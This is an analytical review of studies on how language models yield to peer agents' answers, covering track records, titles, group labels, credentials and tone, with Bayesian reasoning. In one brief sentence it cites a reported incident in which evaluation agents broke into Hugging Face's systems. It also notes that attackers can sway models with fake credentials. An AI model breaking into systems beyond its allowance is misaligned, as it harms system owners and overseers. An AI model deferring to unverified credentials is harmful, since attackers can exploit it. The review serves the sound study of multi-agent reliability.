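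In Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU results, U is 0.591 and 1 − R is 0.247, so accuracy rises by about 3.4 points if d is 0.10. Qu and colleagues' averages are 0.515 for U and 0.629 for 1 − R, which imply a loss of about 1.1 points at the same d. U also exceeds 1 − R in Hussain and Nielbo's averages for GPQA and SimpleQA, and in six of the seven BenchForm models above. The gain could be smaller in practice, because a model and its peers probably disagree most often on hard questions, where its right answers are easiest to overturn.

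Models were easier to mislead than to correct for three small models in one study, but this is not a general rule. Measurements of how often peers mislead a model also vary. When six peers gave wrong answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 79.6% of its right answers in Qu and colleagues' test and 35.3% in BenchForm. Unlike BenchForm, Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation, but the two tests also used different questions and prompt wording.

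Wrong peers do harm even when the model's initial answer is already wrong. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, 56.8% of initially wrong answers switched to the wrong option that all six peers had named. These switches do not change accuracy, but they concentrate errors on one option, which makes a later majority vote more likely to pick it.

### Split and undecided groups

In Qu and colleagues' split group, peers who disagreed with one another still swayed the models. More peers supported the right answer than any other, yet the four models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers, and Mistral-7B abandoned more than half of its own.

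In another experiment, Qu and colleagues varied how many of the six peers took a position. Half of the peers who took a position were right and half were wrong, and the rest said they were unsure. The average share of changed answers rose from the 25.3% mentioned earlier, when no peer took a position, to 31.2% when two did, 31.5% when four did and 34.9% when all six did. They conclude that models respond to the number of peers who take a position, and that each additional one matters less.

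The average combines quite different reactions. Qwen2.5-7B changed only 7.4% of its answers when all six peers were unsure, but 30.1% when two of them named an answer. Llama-3.1-8B changed more of its answers when all six peers were unsure (44.0%) than when all six named an answer (39.4%). Unsure peers also lowered the models' stated confidence by 2.9 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.3 when all six named an answer. Widespread uncertainty is some evidence that a question is hard, so a drop in confidence makes sense even where changing the answer does not.

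Weng and colleagues varied the size of the majority in tests where the peers had a record from earlier rounds. In one test, six peers answered wrongly in the earlier rounds and correctly in the last. Llama3-70B went against them and abandoned 69.9% of the answers it had got right alone. When three of the six instead answered correctly in the earlier rounds and wrongly in the last, the figure fell to 32.6%. The larger group therefore had a stronger effect, even though the model was moving away from the group's answer.

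### Does one dissenter help?

Hussain and Nielbo found that when one of the four peers gave the right answer instead of the wrong one, conformity fell by 7.5 points on MMLU, 8.8 on GPQA and 16 on SimpleQA. Asch saw a larger drop when one other group member was right.

This change takes a vote from the wrong answer, adds one to the right answer, and breaks the group's unanimity. Hussain and Nielbo partly separate these effects with another condition, in which the fourth peer named a different wrong answer. That also broke the unanimity and left three votes for the majority's answer. Resistance on MMLU rose by only about 1.5 points on average, too little to distinguish from no effect, and fell in 14 of the 23 models. On GPQA it fell slightly. The dissenter who was right apparently helped by naming the right answer rather than by showing that the group disagreed.

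Zhu and colleagues reported that a wrong dissenter does help. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 kept noticeably more of their right answers when one extra peer gave a different wrong answer, while Mistral and Qwen2 changed less. Zhu and colleagues added the dissenter without reducing the majority, whereas Hussain and Nielbo took a vote away from the majority. If anything, this should have made dissent more effective in Hussain and Nielbo's later study, so the difference in design does not explain the conflicting results.

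The choice of models may explain it better. Zhu and colleagues saw the clearest benefit in the two models that yielded most to begin with, and an average over 23 models can obscure a benefit to a few. The 95% interval for Hussain and Nielbo's MMLU result, from −1.7 to +5.4 points, is also consistent with a modest improvement. The kind of dissent matters in people too. Both papers cite a 1969 study by Vernon Allen and John Levine, who found that a partner who shared the subject's own answer reduced conformity on every type of question they tried, while a more extreme dissenter reduced it only on some.

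In one BenchForm test, a lone peer who gave the right answer seems to have made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow the wrong majority, as Weng and colleagues suggest. The six peers had been right in earlier rounds. When all six then gave the same wrong answer, the model abandoned about 30% of its right answers. When one of them gave the right answer instead, it abandoned 39.9%.

But their dissenter had a bad record. It gave wrong answers in the earlier rounds, while the other five peers were right, and then gave the right answer in the last round. A model that had learned to distrust this peer would treat its support for an answer as a reason to doubt that answer. Qwen2-72B may therefore have been responding to the dissenter's history rather than to dissent itself, so the result does not contradict Hussain and Nielbo, whose dissenter had no history.

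### Are larger models more independent?

Weng and colleagues concluded that larger models are more independent. The independence rate, which combines the tests with well-reputed and badly reputed peers, rose from 19.6% in Qwen2-7B to 57.6% in Qwen2-72B. Larger models also lost fewer right answers in BenchForm's single-round test with wrong peers, with losses falling from 95.3% to 28.9% in Qwen2 and from 61.1% to 14.7% in Llama3. In Llama3.1, losses stopped falling at 70 billion parameters and were about the same at 405 billion.

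Hussain and Nielbo found no such relationship when they compared conformity with the number of parameters a model uses for each word, which in some designs is far below the total. The correlations were 0.01 on MMLU, 0.10 on GPQA and 0.18 on SimpleQA, none distinguishable from zero.

Both findings can be true because the two studies make different comparisons. Weng and colleagues compared small and large members of the same family, which share much of their training and differ mainly in size. Hussain and Nielbo compared models released by many developers over three years, so a well-trained small model could easily outdo an older large one. Their smallest model also has 14 billion total parameters, so their pool leaves out models with seven or eight billion, which yielded most in BenchForm.

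The advantage of larger models in a family may simply be that they know the answers better. Among Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, the more accurate ones conformed less, with correlations of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA, and they also accepted fewer corrections. Similarly, in BenchForm, right peers corrected 98.7% of Qwen2-7B's errors but only 56.1% of Qwen2-72B's. A larger model that keeps more of its right answers may therefore just be less likely to change its answers in general, and no better at telling right peers from wrong ones.

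A model's accuracy on the task predicts how far it will yield to its peers better than its size does, but even accuracy is only a rough guide. It accounts for about 41% of the variation in yielding between models on MMLU and only about 3% on SimpleQA.

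## Do models learn from a peer's record whom to trust?

In most experiments so far, the subject model receives only its peers' current answers. Agents that work together for longer leave a record, and a model could use it to give more weight to peers that have done well. BenchForm contains two tests of whether models do this.

### Trust and doubt in BenchForm

Weng and colleagues give the model a prompt containing several earlier questions with six peers' answers, then ask it a final question. In the Trust test, the peers answer the earlier questions correctly and then all give the same wrong answer to the final one. In the Doubt test, they answer the earlier questions wrongly and the final one correctly. The model gets no feedback on the earlier answers, so it has to judge them itself to tell whether the peers' record is good or bad.

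Of the questions each model answered correctly alone, the table shows the share it then got wrong, both with no history and after five earlier rounds.

| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Trust test: good record, now wrong | Doubt test: bad record, now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
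| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average of these five | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |

Weng and colleagues conclude from the averages that earlier rounds affect conformity and that models learn to doubt their peers more readily than to trust them, but individual models vary. A good record made Gemma2-27B and the three smallest models less likely to lose a right answer to wrong peers. The five correctly answered questions may also serve as worked examples that help some models with the sixth. The rise in the average from 23.5% to 31.3% comes mostly from Llama3-70B and GPT-4o. Doubt does not always have the larger effect, since GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B lost more right answers in the Trust test than in the Doubt test.

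Some of the losses probably have little to do with the peers. When six peers without a history gave wrong answers, Llama3-70B lost 14.7% of its right answers, yet its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points. It must have answered at least 64% of the questions correctly alone, because in the Doubt test it lost 69.9% of its right answers and its accuracy fell by 44.7 points. The 14.7% loss therefore amounts to at least 9 points of accuracy, and the model must have gained back at least 7 points on questions it had first got wrong, although no peer named the right answer. Many of its answers evidently changed just because the prompt did. In the Trust test, its accuracy fell by 25.5 points, far more than such instability alone would be likely to produce.

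Weng and colleagues call all these figures "conformity rates", but the term is also open to dispute in the Doubt test, where a model loses a right answer by moving away from the answer all its peers have just given. If conformity means adopting the peers' answer, this is the opposite. It would be odd to call Llama3.1-70B conformist for abandoning nearly three quarters of its right answers when a group with a bad record endorsed them, since it was also the most resistant of the nine models to wrong peers without a history.

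Comparing 47.2% with 23.5% also understates the effect of a bad record. The 23.5% was measured with peers who contradict the model, whereas the peers in the Doubt test confirm its answer. A better baseline would be the share of right answers a model abandons when peers without a history confirm them, which should be close to zero.

Qwen2-7B was unusual in losing only 27.5% of its right answers in the Doubt test. Weng and colleagues suggest that it did not come to doubt its peers. This is plausible, because a model that cannot solve the earlier questions cannot tell that its peers got them wrong. But Qwen2-7B also gave up nearly all its right answers when peers with no track record answered wrongly, so it may just repeat whatever the group said last.

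### How much should a record count?

The formula for the weight of a peer's answer needs the peer's accuracy, q, and a record supplies an estimate of it. Suppose the model begins with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the peer has then been right k times in n rounds, the best estimate of q is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With four options and errors that fall evenly on the wrong ones, the peer's next answer should multiply the odds of the option it names by

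3(k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

| Earlier rounds | Ratio if the peer was always right | Ratio if the peer was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One | 6 | 1.5 |
| Two | 9 | 1 |
| Five | 18 | 0.5 |

A model should give up its answer to a stranger only if its confidence in that answer is below 50%, assuming the rest of its confidence is spread evenly over the other options. It should yield to a peer with five right answers out of five if its confidence is below about 86%. Yielding in the Trust test can therefore be reasonable, because the evidence favoured the peers until the experimenter made them wrong. The average rise of about 8 points even looks small for evidence six times as strong.

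Some distrust of the peer is reasonable in the Doubt test too. In the earlier example, a model that was 80% sure of A gave it odds of 12 to 1 over each rival answer. If a peer that has been wrong all five times now names A, those odds fall to 6 to 1 and the model's confidence falls to 67%. The model should therefore be less sure of A but still choose it.

BenchForm has six such peers. They have given identical answers in every round, so they look like a single source, and a careful model should count them roughly once. If they were independent, their support would halve the odds six times and leave the model only 6% sure of A. A model that counts them once should abandon a right answer only if its odds over the closest rival were below 2 to 1. The average loss of 47.2% would then be rational only if nearly half of the right answers had started with odds that low, which seems unlikely even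 on hard questions.

When Weng and colleagues lengthened the history from one round to five, Llama3-70B's losses rose from 33.9% to 44.4% in the Trust test and from 62.3% to 69.9% in the Doubt test. Its independence rate, the share of right answers it kept in both tests, fell from 35.1% to 28.6%, and Qwen2-72B's fell from 61.1% to 57.6%. They suggest that longer interaction may impair independent thinking. The figures would also fit a model that learns from evidence, since a longer record should influence it more than a short one.

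Llama3-70B's reaction to a single round is harder to defend. After the peers give one wrong answer, the ratio is still 1.5, so their support for an answer in the next round should count slightly in that answer's favour. Yet the model already abandoned 62.3% of its right answers when these peers endorsed them. Such rapid distrust would make sense if the model had treated the peers as likely to be habitually wrong from the start. It would also make more sense on questions with only two options, where one wrong answer already lowers the ratio to one half.

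It is also possible that the model forms no view of its peers. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so after several rounds of wrong answers, a model might add another. An experimenter could check this by giving the model the same history and then asking the last question without any peer answers. A model that distrusts its peers should then answer correctly, while one that continues the pattern should still answer wrongly.

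### Rapport in KAIROS

BenchForm compares peers with perfect records and peers with very poor ones. Song and colleagues designed KAIROS to vary a peer's record by degrees, and to vary what the peers do next independently of that record. They published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*. In the paper, "rapport" means how often a peer's past answers matched the model's own. The paper's first version often called this "trust".

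The test has three steps.

1. The researchers first ask the model each question alone and sample its answer repeatedly. This shows which option it prefers, how sure it is, and which of the other options it finds plausible.
2. They then write the history of a quiz in which three to six other players have taken part over four earlier rounds. The players' past answers agree with the model's own in anything from 0% to 100% of cases.
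3. Finally, they put the question to the model again, now with the other players' answers to it. The peers may support the model's first answer, oppose it with a plausible wrong option ("oppose-hard"), or oppose it with an easier one ("oppose-easy"), which is the least plausible wrong answer if the model was right and the correct answer if it was wrong.

The questions test reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem solving. The peers' answers come from the model's own distribution of answers, so the researchers can tailor the pressure to each model. This is useful because models may differ in which wrong options they are likely to choose.

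Results for Qwen2.5-14B show how rapport and the peers' current behaviour interact.

| The model's first answer | What the peers now answer | Outcome | No rapport (0) | Full rapport (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same right answer | Kept | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Right | A plausible wrong option | Kept | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Right | The least plausible wrong option | Kept | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Corrected | 9.2% | 2.9% |
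| Wrong | The right answer | Corrected | 67.1% | 72.5% |

The record matters. As rapport rises from nothing to its maximum, the model becomes more likely to do what its peers suggest in every row. But the effect is larger when the peers are wrong. The model's resistance to wrong peers falls by 13.5 points when the wrong option is plausible and by 22.4 when it is implausible, while right peers correct only 5.4 points more of the model's errors. This may be partly because right peers already corrected two thirds of the errors without any rapport.

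Peers' current answers still affect a model more than their history does. Even with no rapport, replacing support with plausible opposition lowers the share of right answers the model keeps by 27.9 points, about twice the effect that the full range of rapport has under such opposition. Across the models Song and colleagues tested in the first version, resistance averaged 31.7 points higher with supportive peers than under plausible opposition, and 23.4 points higher than under implausible opposition. Rapport changed which answers the models chose but barely changed their confidence in them.

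With no rapport, Qwen2.5-14B resists an implausible wrong option better than a plausible one, as expected. With full rapport, it resists the plausible one better, but only by 2.8 points, which could be chance. The reversal could also mean that a familiar group can persuade the model of almost anything. A more charitable explanation is that an implausible answer is stronger evidence when it comes from a reliable peer. If peers who err usually pick the plausible wrong option, a reliable peer that picks an implausible one has probably not made the usual mistake.

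The fourth row may matter most for real systems. When the model is wrong and familiar peers repeat its mistake, its chance of finding the right answer drops from 9.2% to 2.9%. Agents that share a model's errors, such as copies of it, will tend to build the most rapport with it. Such a group would become more certain of its shared mistakes the longer it worked together.

### Is agreement a good guide to accuracy?

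Rapport differs from accuracy, since a peer that repeats all the model's mistakes has full rapport while one that corrects them all has none. But without feedback, a model has little else to judge a peer by. The same limit applies to BenchForm, where a model can tell that a peer was right only by working out the answer itself. In both benchmarks, the record available to the model largely shows how often the peer agreed with the model's own judgment.

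Agreement is useful evidence if that judgment is good. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time on four-option questions, and a peer errs independently of it and chooses evenly among the wrong options. The chance that the two agree is then

0.65q + 0.35(1 − q)/3

which rises from about 12% for a peer that is never right to 65% for one that always is. Starting from a uniform prior, a model that has agreed with the peer in all four rounds should estimate q at about 0.80, which gives the peer's next answer a ratio of about 12. Had the model known for certain that the peer was right all four times, the ratio would be 15. A peer that has never agreed with the model gets a ratio of about 1.1, so its answer should count for almost nothing.

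By this standard, it is sensible to give more weight to peers with more rapport, and Qwen2.5-14B adjusts too little for it. The model should almost ignore peers who have never agreed with it, yet it abandons about a third of its right answers when they offer a plausible alternative. Peers with full rapport should have far more influence, but they raise that share only to 46%. Some of the answers lost without rapport were presumably guesses that a slightly different prompt could also have changed.

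How well agreement indicates a peer's accuracy depends on the model's own competence and on whether the peer makes its mistakes independently. If a model guesses at random among four options, any peer will agree with it a quarter of the time, so agreement reveals nothing about the peer's accuracy. Two copies of one model will agree on most questions whether or not they are right, so a long history of agreement between them mainly shows that they are alike.

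### Wrong opposition is common in the script

KAIROS presents its three kinds of peer behaviour equally often, which affects how much harm rapport appears to do. Peers who oppose the model are always wrong when its first answer is right, and right half the time when its first answer is wrong. If a model answers 65% of the questions correctly alone, peers who disagree with it are therefore right only 17.5% of the time. Live peers that were as accurate as the model and made independent errors would be right in about 42% of disagreements.

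Qwen2.5-14B is a fair example, since it averaged about 65% over the four kinds of question when it answered alone. Under the mix in KAIROS, going from no rapport to full rapport cuts the share of right answers it keeps from 79% to 68%, which lowers its accuracy by about 7 points. Changes in how many errors it corrects could offset at most 1.5 of those points. If its peers were right as often as it is, the same rates of yielding would imply a loss of 1.5 points or less, because peers who opposed or supported its answer would more often be right. So most of the apparent harm from rapport in this model comes from how often the script makes familiar peers wrong.

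Overall accuracy losses in KAIROS are modest, considering how often the peers are wrong. In the later results, models with up to 32 billion parameters lost an average of 5.65% of their original accuracy, and larger ones lost 3.64%. These averages cover all levels of rapport, so they measure the effect of the whole social setting, not just the peers' record.

### Learning from feedback

If the model could see which past answers were right, an experimenter could separate trust in accurate peers from trust in like-minded ones. Suppose a peer disagreed with the model in all four earlier rounds, and the history shows that the peer was right each time. Its rapport is zero, but its next answer should multiply the odds of the option it names by 15. The history also shows that the model's own answers to such questions are poor, so the model should defer to this peer. A model that responds only to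 agreement would keep ignoring it. If a peer instead agreed with the model four times and was wrong each time, its rapport is at its maximum, but its next answer should lower the odds of the option it names, multiplying them by 0.6.

Feedback also makes it possible to test whether a model tracks each peer's reliability separately. A test could use six peers, one of whom has been right in all five earlier rounds while the other five have always been wrong. If the reliable peer now answers A and the others answer B, a model that follows the majority will choose B. A model that applies the formula will strongly favour A, because the reliable peer multiplies the odds of A by 18, while the others halve the odds of B if they are copies of one source and lower them further if they are independent. BenchForm's dissenter with a bad record was an accidental test of this kind, but the result is hard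 to interpret without feedback.

*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* describes its peers as varying in reliability, and lists expert and novice roles, noisy crowds and adversarial peers among the conditions that KAIROS can create. If the prompt says who the expert is, these roles test something other than learning. To show that a model learns who is an expert, an experimenter would have to leave the roles unstated and let the model work them out from the peers' results.

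A peer's reliability can also change, for instance when a developer replaces the model behind an agent or an attacker takes over the agent. After ten right answers and three wrong ones, the formula still gives the peer's next answer a ratio of about 8, because it weights all thirteen rounds equally. If the three errors were the most recent, and the model has reason to think that the peer has changed, it should discount the older rounds and trust the peer much less. In BenchForm's Trust test, the peers are right five times and then wrong once. No later round follows, so the test cannot measure whether the model notices the change.

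## Do titles, group labels and tone change a peer's influence?

Anyone who writes a prompt can give a peer a title, a group label or a confident tone, even if the peer has no record of accuracy. Such a cue should change how much weight a model gives the peer's answer only if the cue is evidence of how accurate the peer is or how independent it is of the others. In the earlier four-option example, a peer that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 7. If a model has reason to think that a "senior expert" is right 80% of the time, the factor rises to 12. If it learns only that the peer belongs to Group Green, the factor should stay at 7.

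### Titles

Designers often use titles to divide work among agents. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, agents write software together in roles such as chief technology officer, product manager and programmer. Qu and colleagues tested whether a title also adds influence by putting one in brackets after a peer's name, as in "Jack (team leader)". The other titles were research director, senior expert, department head and principal investigator. In the first experiment, one of the six peers had a title.

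| The six peers' answers | Outcome | No titles | One titled peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, three right | Right answers lost | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| Split, three right | Wrong answers corrected | 32.7% | 30.4% |
| All wrong | Right answers lost | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| All right | Wrong answers corrected | 51.5% | 54.0% |

When the group was split, one title raised the loss of right answers by 5 points, about a tenth of the effect of a unanimous wrong group. The title increased the loss in all four models, from 2.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B to 7.5 in Llama-3.1-8B.

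The 5 points may understate how much a title increases a wrong peer's influence. Half of the peers in the split group were right, and giving one of them a title should protect right answers. If right and wrong peers received the title equally often, the two effects partly cancelled out. In a unanimous group, a title can add less influence because every peer already supports the same answer.

In a second experiment, between one and five of the six peers had titles. All the titled peers endorsed one option, right or wrong, and the untitled peers opposed them. Going from one titled peer to five raised the rate at which models switched to the endorsed option by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues conclude that authority labels draw models toward an answer whether or not it is correct. But each added title also moved a vote to the titled side, so a minority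 of one became a majority of five. Earlier results suggest that this shift in votes would have had a large effect even without titles. Running the same splits without titles would show how much the titles added.

The clearest risk for a designer is therefore that a title on the wrong agent can change the outcome in a divided group. Qu and colleagues recommend giving an agent extra weight only for its past accuracy or its reliability on the current task.

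### What a title does to the agent that holds it

A title may also change the behaviour of the agent that carries it. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) had two live agents discuss which of two texts was better. One agent was called "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles. The researchers sorted these titles into formal office (judge, foreman, management), personal standing (supervisor, leader, mentor) and expertise (specialist, expert, attorney), following a theory of power by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven. They chose a task with no definite right answer so that the agents would not agree simply because both had found it.

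The agents were two copies of either GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1. They discussed each of 140 pairs of texts over twelve alternating turns and gave their scores outside the conversation. Choi and colleagues recorded the titled agent's verdict after its first turn and counted how often the untitled agent's verdict matched it before and after the conversation.

Agreement usually rose. With DeepSeek R1 and the title "expert", it rose from 82.5% to 95% on the larger of the two sets of texts. But two agents who read each other's arguments might converge even without a title, so the researchers took conversations between two untitled agents, changed only the second agent's name to a title, and collected the verdicts again.

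Two untitled copies of GPT-4o initially agreed on 91.3% of the larger set. Giving the second copy a title changed its verdicts often enough that initial agreement fell to between 54% and 74%, although the text of the conversation was the same. Choi and colleagues infer that authority works mainly because titled agents hold their position while untitled ones give in.

The first half of that inference needs more evidence. They recorded the titled agent's verdict only once, so they did not measure whether it held its position over twelve turns. Ties may also explain part of the fall in agreement, since titled GPT-4o agents scored both texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases in the first experiment. With DeepSeek R1, the initial fall was smaller on the larger set. There was no fall on the other set, where untitled pairs agreed on 86.7% of the texts and pairs with a titled agent agreed on 85% to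 92%.

The paper also reports that titles of expertise and personal standing carry more influence than titles of formal office. The GPT-4o results support this. On the larger set in the first experiment, the model's agreement rose by an average of about 2 points by the fourth turn for titles of office, and by about 8 for the other two kinds. DeepSeek R1's agreement rose by about 10 points for office, 12 for standing and 10 for expertise, and on the smaller set it rose most for office. The ranking may therefore be specific to GPT-4o.

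If titles do make their holders more independent, a designer could give a reviewer one to keep it from just repeating an earlier verdict, though this would help only if the reviewer judged well. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that lower-status agents in simulated conversations were more likely to follow harmful requests. Obeying a request is different from adopting a peer's answer, but a designer who makes one agent subordinate to another should check that it still refuses harmful requests.

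### Group labels

Soffer and colleagues tested group labels, most of which, unlike titles, don't hint at competence. They gave 12 open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) questions from nine tasks, using only questions that each model had already answered correctly alone. Seven scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer. One sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and a label after each peer's name showed whether that peer belonged to the same group.

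The researchers divided the participants in three ways. The first put the model in Group Blue and the others in Blue or Green, without explaining what the colours meant. The second separated AI assistants from humans, and the third separated the model's own family, such as Llama, from GPT models. Without any labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

| Division | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
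|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

People show a similar pattern. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues in which conformity was 32% without groups, 58% under pressure from the subject's own group and 8% under pressure from another. In people, pressure from their own group raised conformity by 26 points, compared with 3.5 in the models. The effect of outsiders was more similar, cutting conformity to a quarter of its normal level in people and to about a third in models with colour labels.

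The colour result is the hardest to defend as reasoning from evidence, because a group's colour has no bearing on its accuracy. Swapping Blue and Green changed the rates by less than a point, so the effect did not come from a preference for one colour. The family result may be just as hard to defend, because models from one family tend to share errors. Their agreement should count for less than agreement among equally accurate models from other families, but the tested models gave it more weight.

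The models clearly discounted every group of outsiders except the human majority. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people. The models may instead have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, in which case the baseline was already a human majority. Either way, a wrong AI majority persuaded the models more often than a wrong human one, by 5.6 points.

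Every majority in this experiment was wrong, so distrust of outsiders protected the models' accuracy. The same distrust would presumably have made them miss corrections if the outsiders had been right, but the experiment couldn't test this because it included only questions that the models could already answer.

### A right answer from the other group

In a further test, one of the seven peers, the ally, gave the right answer. Without group labels, the ally barely changed average conformity, which was 14.1% with the ally and 13.3% without. Conformity fell slightly in all four models with at least 27 billion parameters but rose in five smaller ones. With labels, the effect depended on whether the ally belonged to the majority's group.

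| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the majority's group | Ally from the opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

When the majority consisted of outsiders and the ally belonged to the model's own group, conformity fell, as expected if the model took the ally's answer as evidence. The 21.4% result is surprising because the wrong answer became more popular even though it had lost one vote from the model's own group and the right answer had gained one from an outsider. The models behaved as if an outsider's support were a reason to reject an answer, which, by the earlier formula, makes sense only if the outsider does worse than random guessing.

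Mixed labels may also have made the division more noticeable. The model can ignore a label that all seven peers share, but when six have one label and the seventh has another, each label goes with one of the two competing answers, and one of those answers becomes that of the model's own group. This explanation would also fit the 5.2% figure.

The AI and human labels are the most relevant to a system that mixes AI and human reviewers. The models conformed to a wrong AI majority 17.4% of the time when it was unanimous and 20.0% of the time when one peer labelled human gave the right answer. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, the human-labelled peer instead lowered conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%. Both changes are small, but the first suggests that a designer should not rely on a single labelled human to correct a group of agents.

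### How solid are the group effects?

Llama-3.2-3B strongly affects these averages. It conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and every kind of group label made it conform less. Excluding this model makes the average favouritism towards a model's own group slightly larger in all three divisions. The other eleven models conformed only about 10.8% of the time on average without labels.

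This outlier could account for part of the drop with outsiders, since it started with the highest conformity rate, but not for all of the drop with colour labels. Even if Llama-3.2-3B had stopped conforming entirely, the other eleven models' rates would still have had to fall by an average of about 6 points to bring the overall rate to 4.2%.

Soffer and colleagues also list 56 comparisons for these three divisions, with and without reasoning, and do not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0009. The increases for the model's own group and the 4.6-point rise caused by an ally from the other group do not meet that threshold. The drop with colour labels does (0.0006), as do the direct comparisons between the two kinds of majority when the models answered without reasoning. It is therefore fairly safe to say that these models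 followed their own group more than another, but it is less certain how much of the gap comes from favouring insiders.

With reasoning, overall conformity fell to 6.7%. The models still followed their own group's majority more than the other group's, by 2.4 points on average. All the models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and none is among the leading models of 2026, so the size of these effects in newer systems is unknown.

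### Credentials

Soffer and colleagues also tested labels that hint at trustworthiness. They described peers as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" in one version, and as "safety-audited" or "unaudited" in another. When the prompt didn't say whether the model itself had the credential, a wrong majority with the credential raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, and a wrong majority without it lowered conformity to 6.2%. When the prompt said that the model had the credential too, conformity was 23.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

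An ally also increased conformity here, and by more than with the group labels. When the model and the wrong majority had the credential but the one peer with the right answer lacked it, conformity reached 35.8%, 12.3 points higher than with the same majority and no ally. That increase would remain statistically significant after a strict correction, which makes the smaller increase with the group labels more credible.

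Some of this distrust is reasonable, because an "unaligned" system might be trying to deceive. But a safety audit is weak evidence of whether an agent can answer an exam question, and the models could not check the claim. In a real system, an attacker could gain influence by adding one sentence to a message. Soffer and colleagues recommend that software outside the model verify each sender's identity and credentials. A designer can also leave group names, vendors and credentials out of the prompt where the task does not need them.

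Agents may form groups without a designer's help. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems and called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective".

### Tone

Hussain and Nielbo kept the wrong answer the same and changed how four peers expressed it. Plain peers said things like "The answer is A." Certain peers said, "I am absolutely certain the answer is A." A third set added a short reason: "It aligns with the standard interpretation." The table shows how often the 23 models switched from a right answer to their peers' wrong one.

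| Four wrong peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Stated certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| One-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Sounding certain made the peers less persuasive to 21 of the 23 models on MMLU and GPQA and to all 23 on SimpleQA. Giving a one-line reason raised conformity in only 14, 12 and 16 models on those datasets, respectively, so its small average effect does not describe a typical model well.

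Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat a stated reason as evidence and stated certainty as grounds for suspicion. But the sentence that served as a reason would fit almost any answer to any question, so any persuasive effect it had came from sounding like a reason. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about real arguments, which refer to the question and which an adversary can write at length.

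Certainty may have made the wrong peers less persuasive because four assistants who are all "absolutely certain" about a hard question can seem overconfident. But Hussain and Nielbo used only one prompt template for each condition, so the result may depend on that phrase. They also tested certainty only with wrong peers, so it is unknown whether it would make right peers less persuasive too.

Other researchers have found the reverse. Reviewing earlier work, Qu and colleagues report that models are more likely to revise their answers when peers appear more confident, citing Zhu's and Weng's teams and *Herd Behavior* (2025) by Young-Min Cho, Sharath Chandra Guntuku and Lyle Ungar. The findings could both be true if a confident peer is more persuasive than a hesitant one, but an emphatic peer is less persuasive than one who just states the answer. Giving the same models hesitant, plain and emphatic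 versions of the same answers would test this.

Stated confidence is useful evidence only if it varies with accuracy. If a peer claims certainty only on questions where it is right 95% of the time, its answer should multiply the odds by 57 in the four-option example. The claim adds nothing if the peer makes it every time. Telling every agent to sound confident therefore removes a signal that other agents could have used. Based on Hussain and Nielbo's evidence, it also may not make the agents more persuasive.

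## How does a model's confidence in its own answer affect whether it yields?

A model should switch to a peer's answer only if that answer is stronger evidence than the evidence the model already had. Earlier examples expressed the model's initial confidence as odds, such as 12 to 1 for A over B. In an experiment, the researcher has to estimate these odds, and the usual methods can give different results for the same answer.

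### Three measures of self-confidence

If a model's probabilities are accessible, a researcher can see how likely it is to answer A, B, C or D. Entropy, which KAIROS uses to measure how sure a model is, condenses these probabilities into one number:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

With four options, H is 0 bits if the model puts all its probability on one option and 2 bits if it gives all four equal probability.

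| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Entropy | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 97 to 1 |
| 0.80, 0.067, 0.067, 0.067 | 1.04 bits | 12 to 1 |
| 0.52, 0.48, 0, 0 | 1.00 bits | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 1 to 1 |

The second and third rows have almost the same entropy, but a peer who names B should switch the model from A to B far more easily in the third. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, but not how close the probability of the peer's option is to that of the model's favourite.

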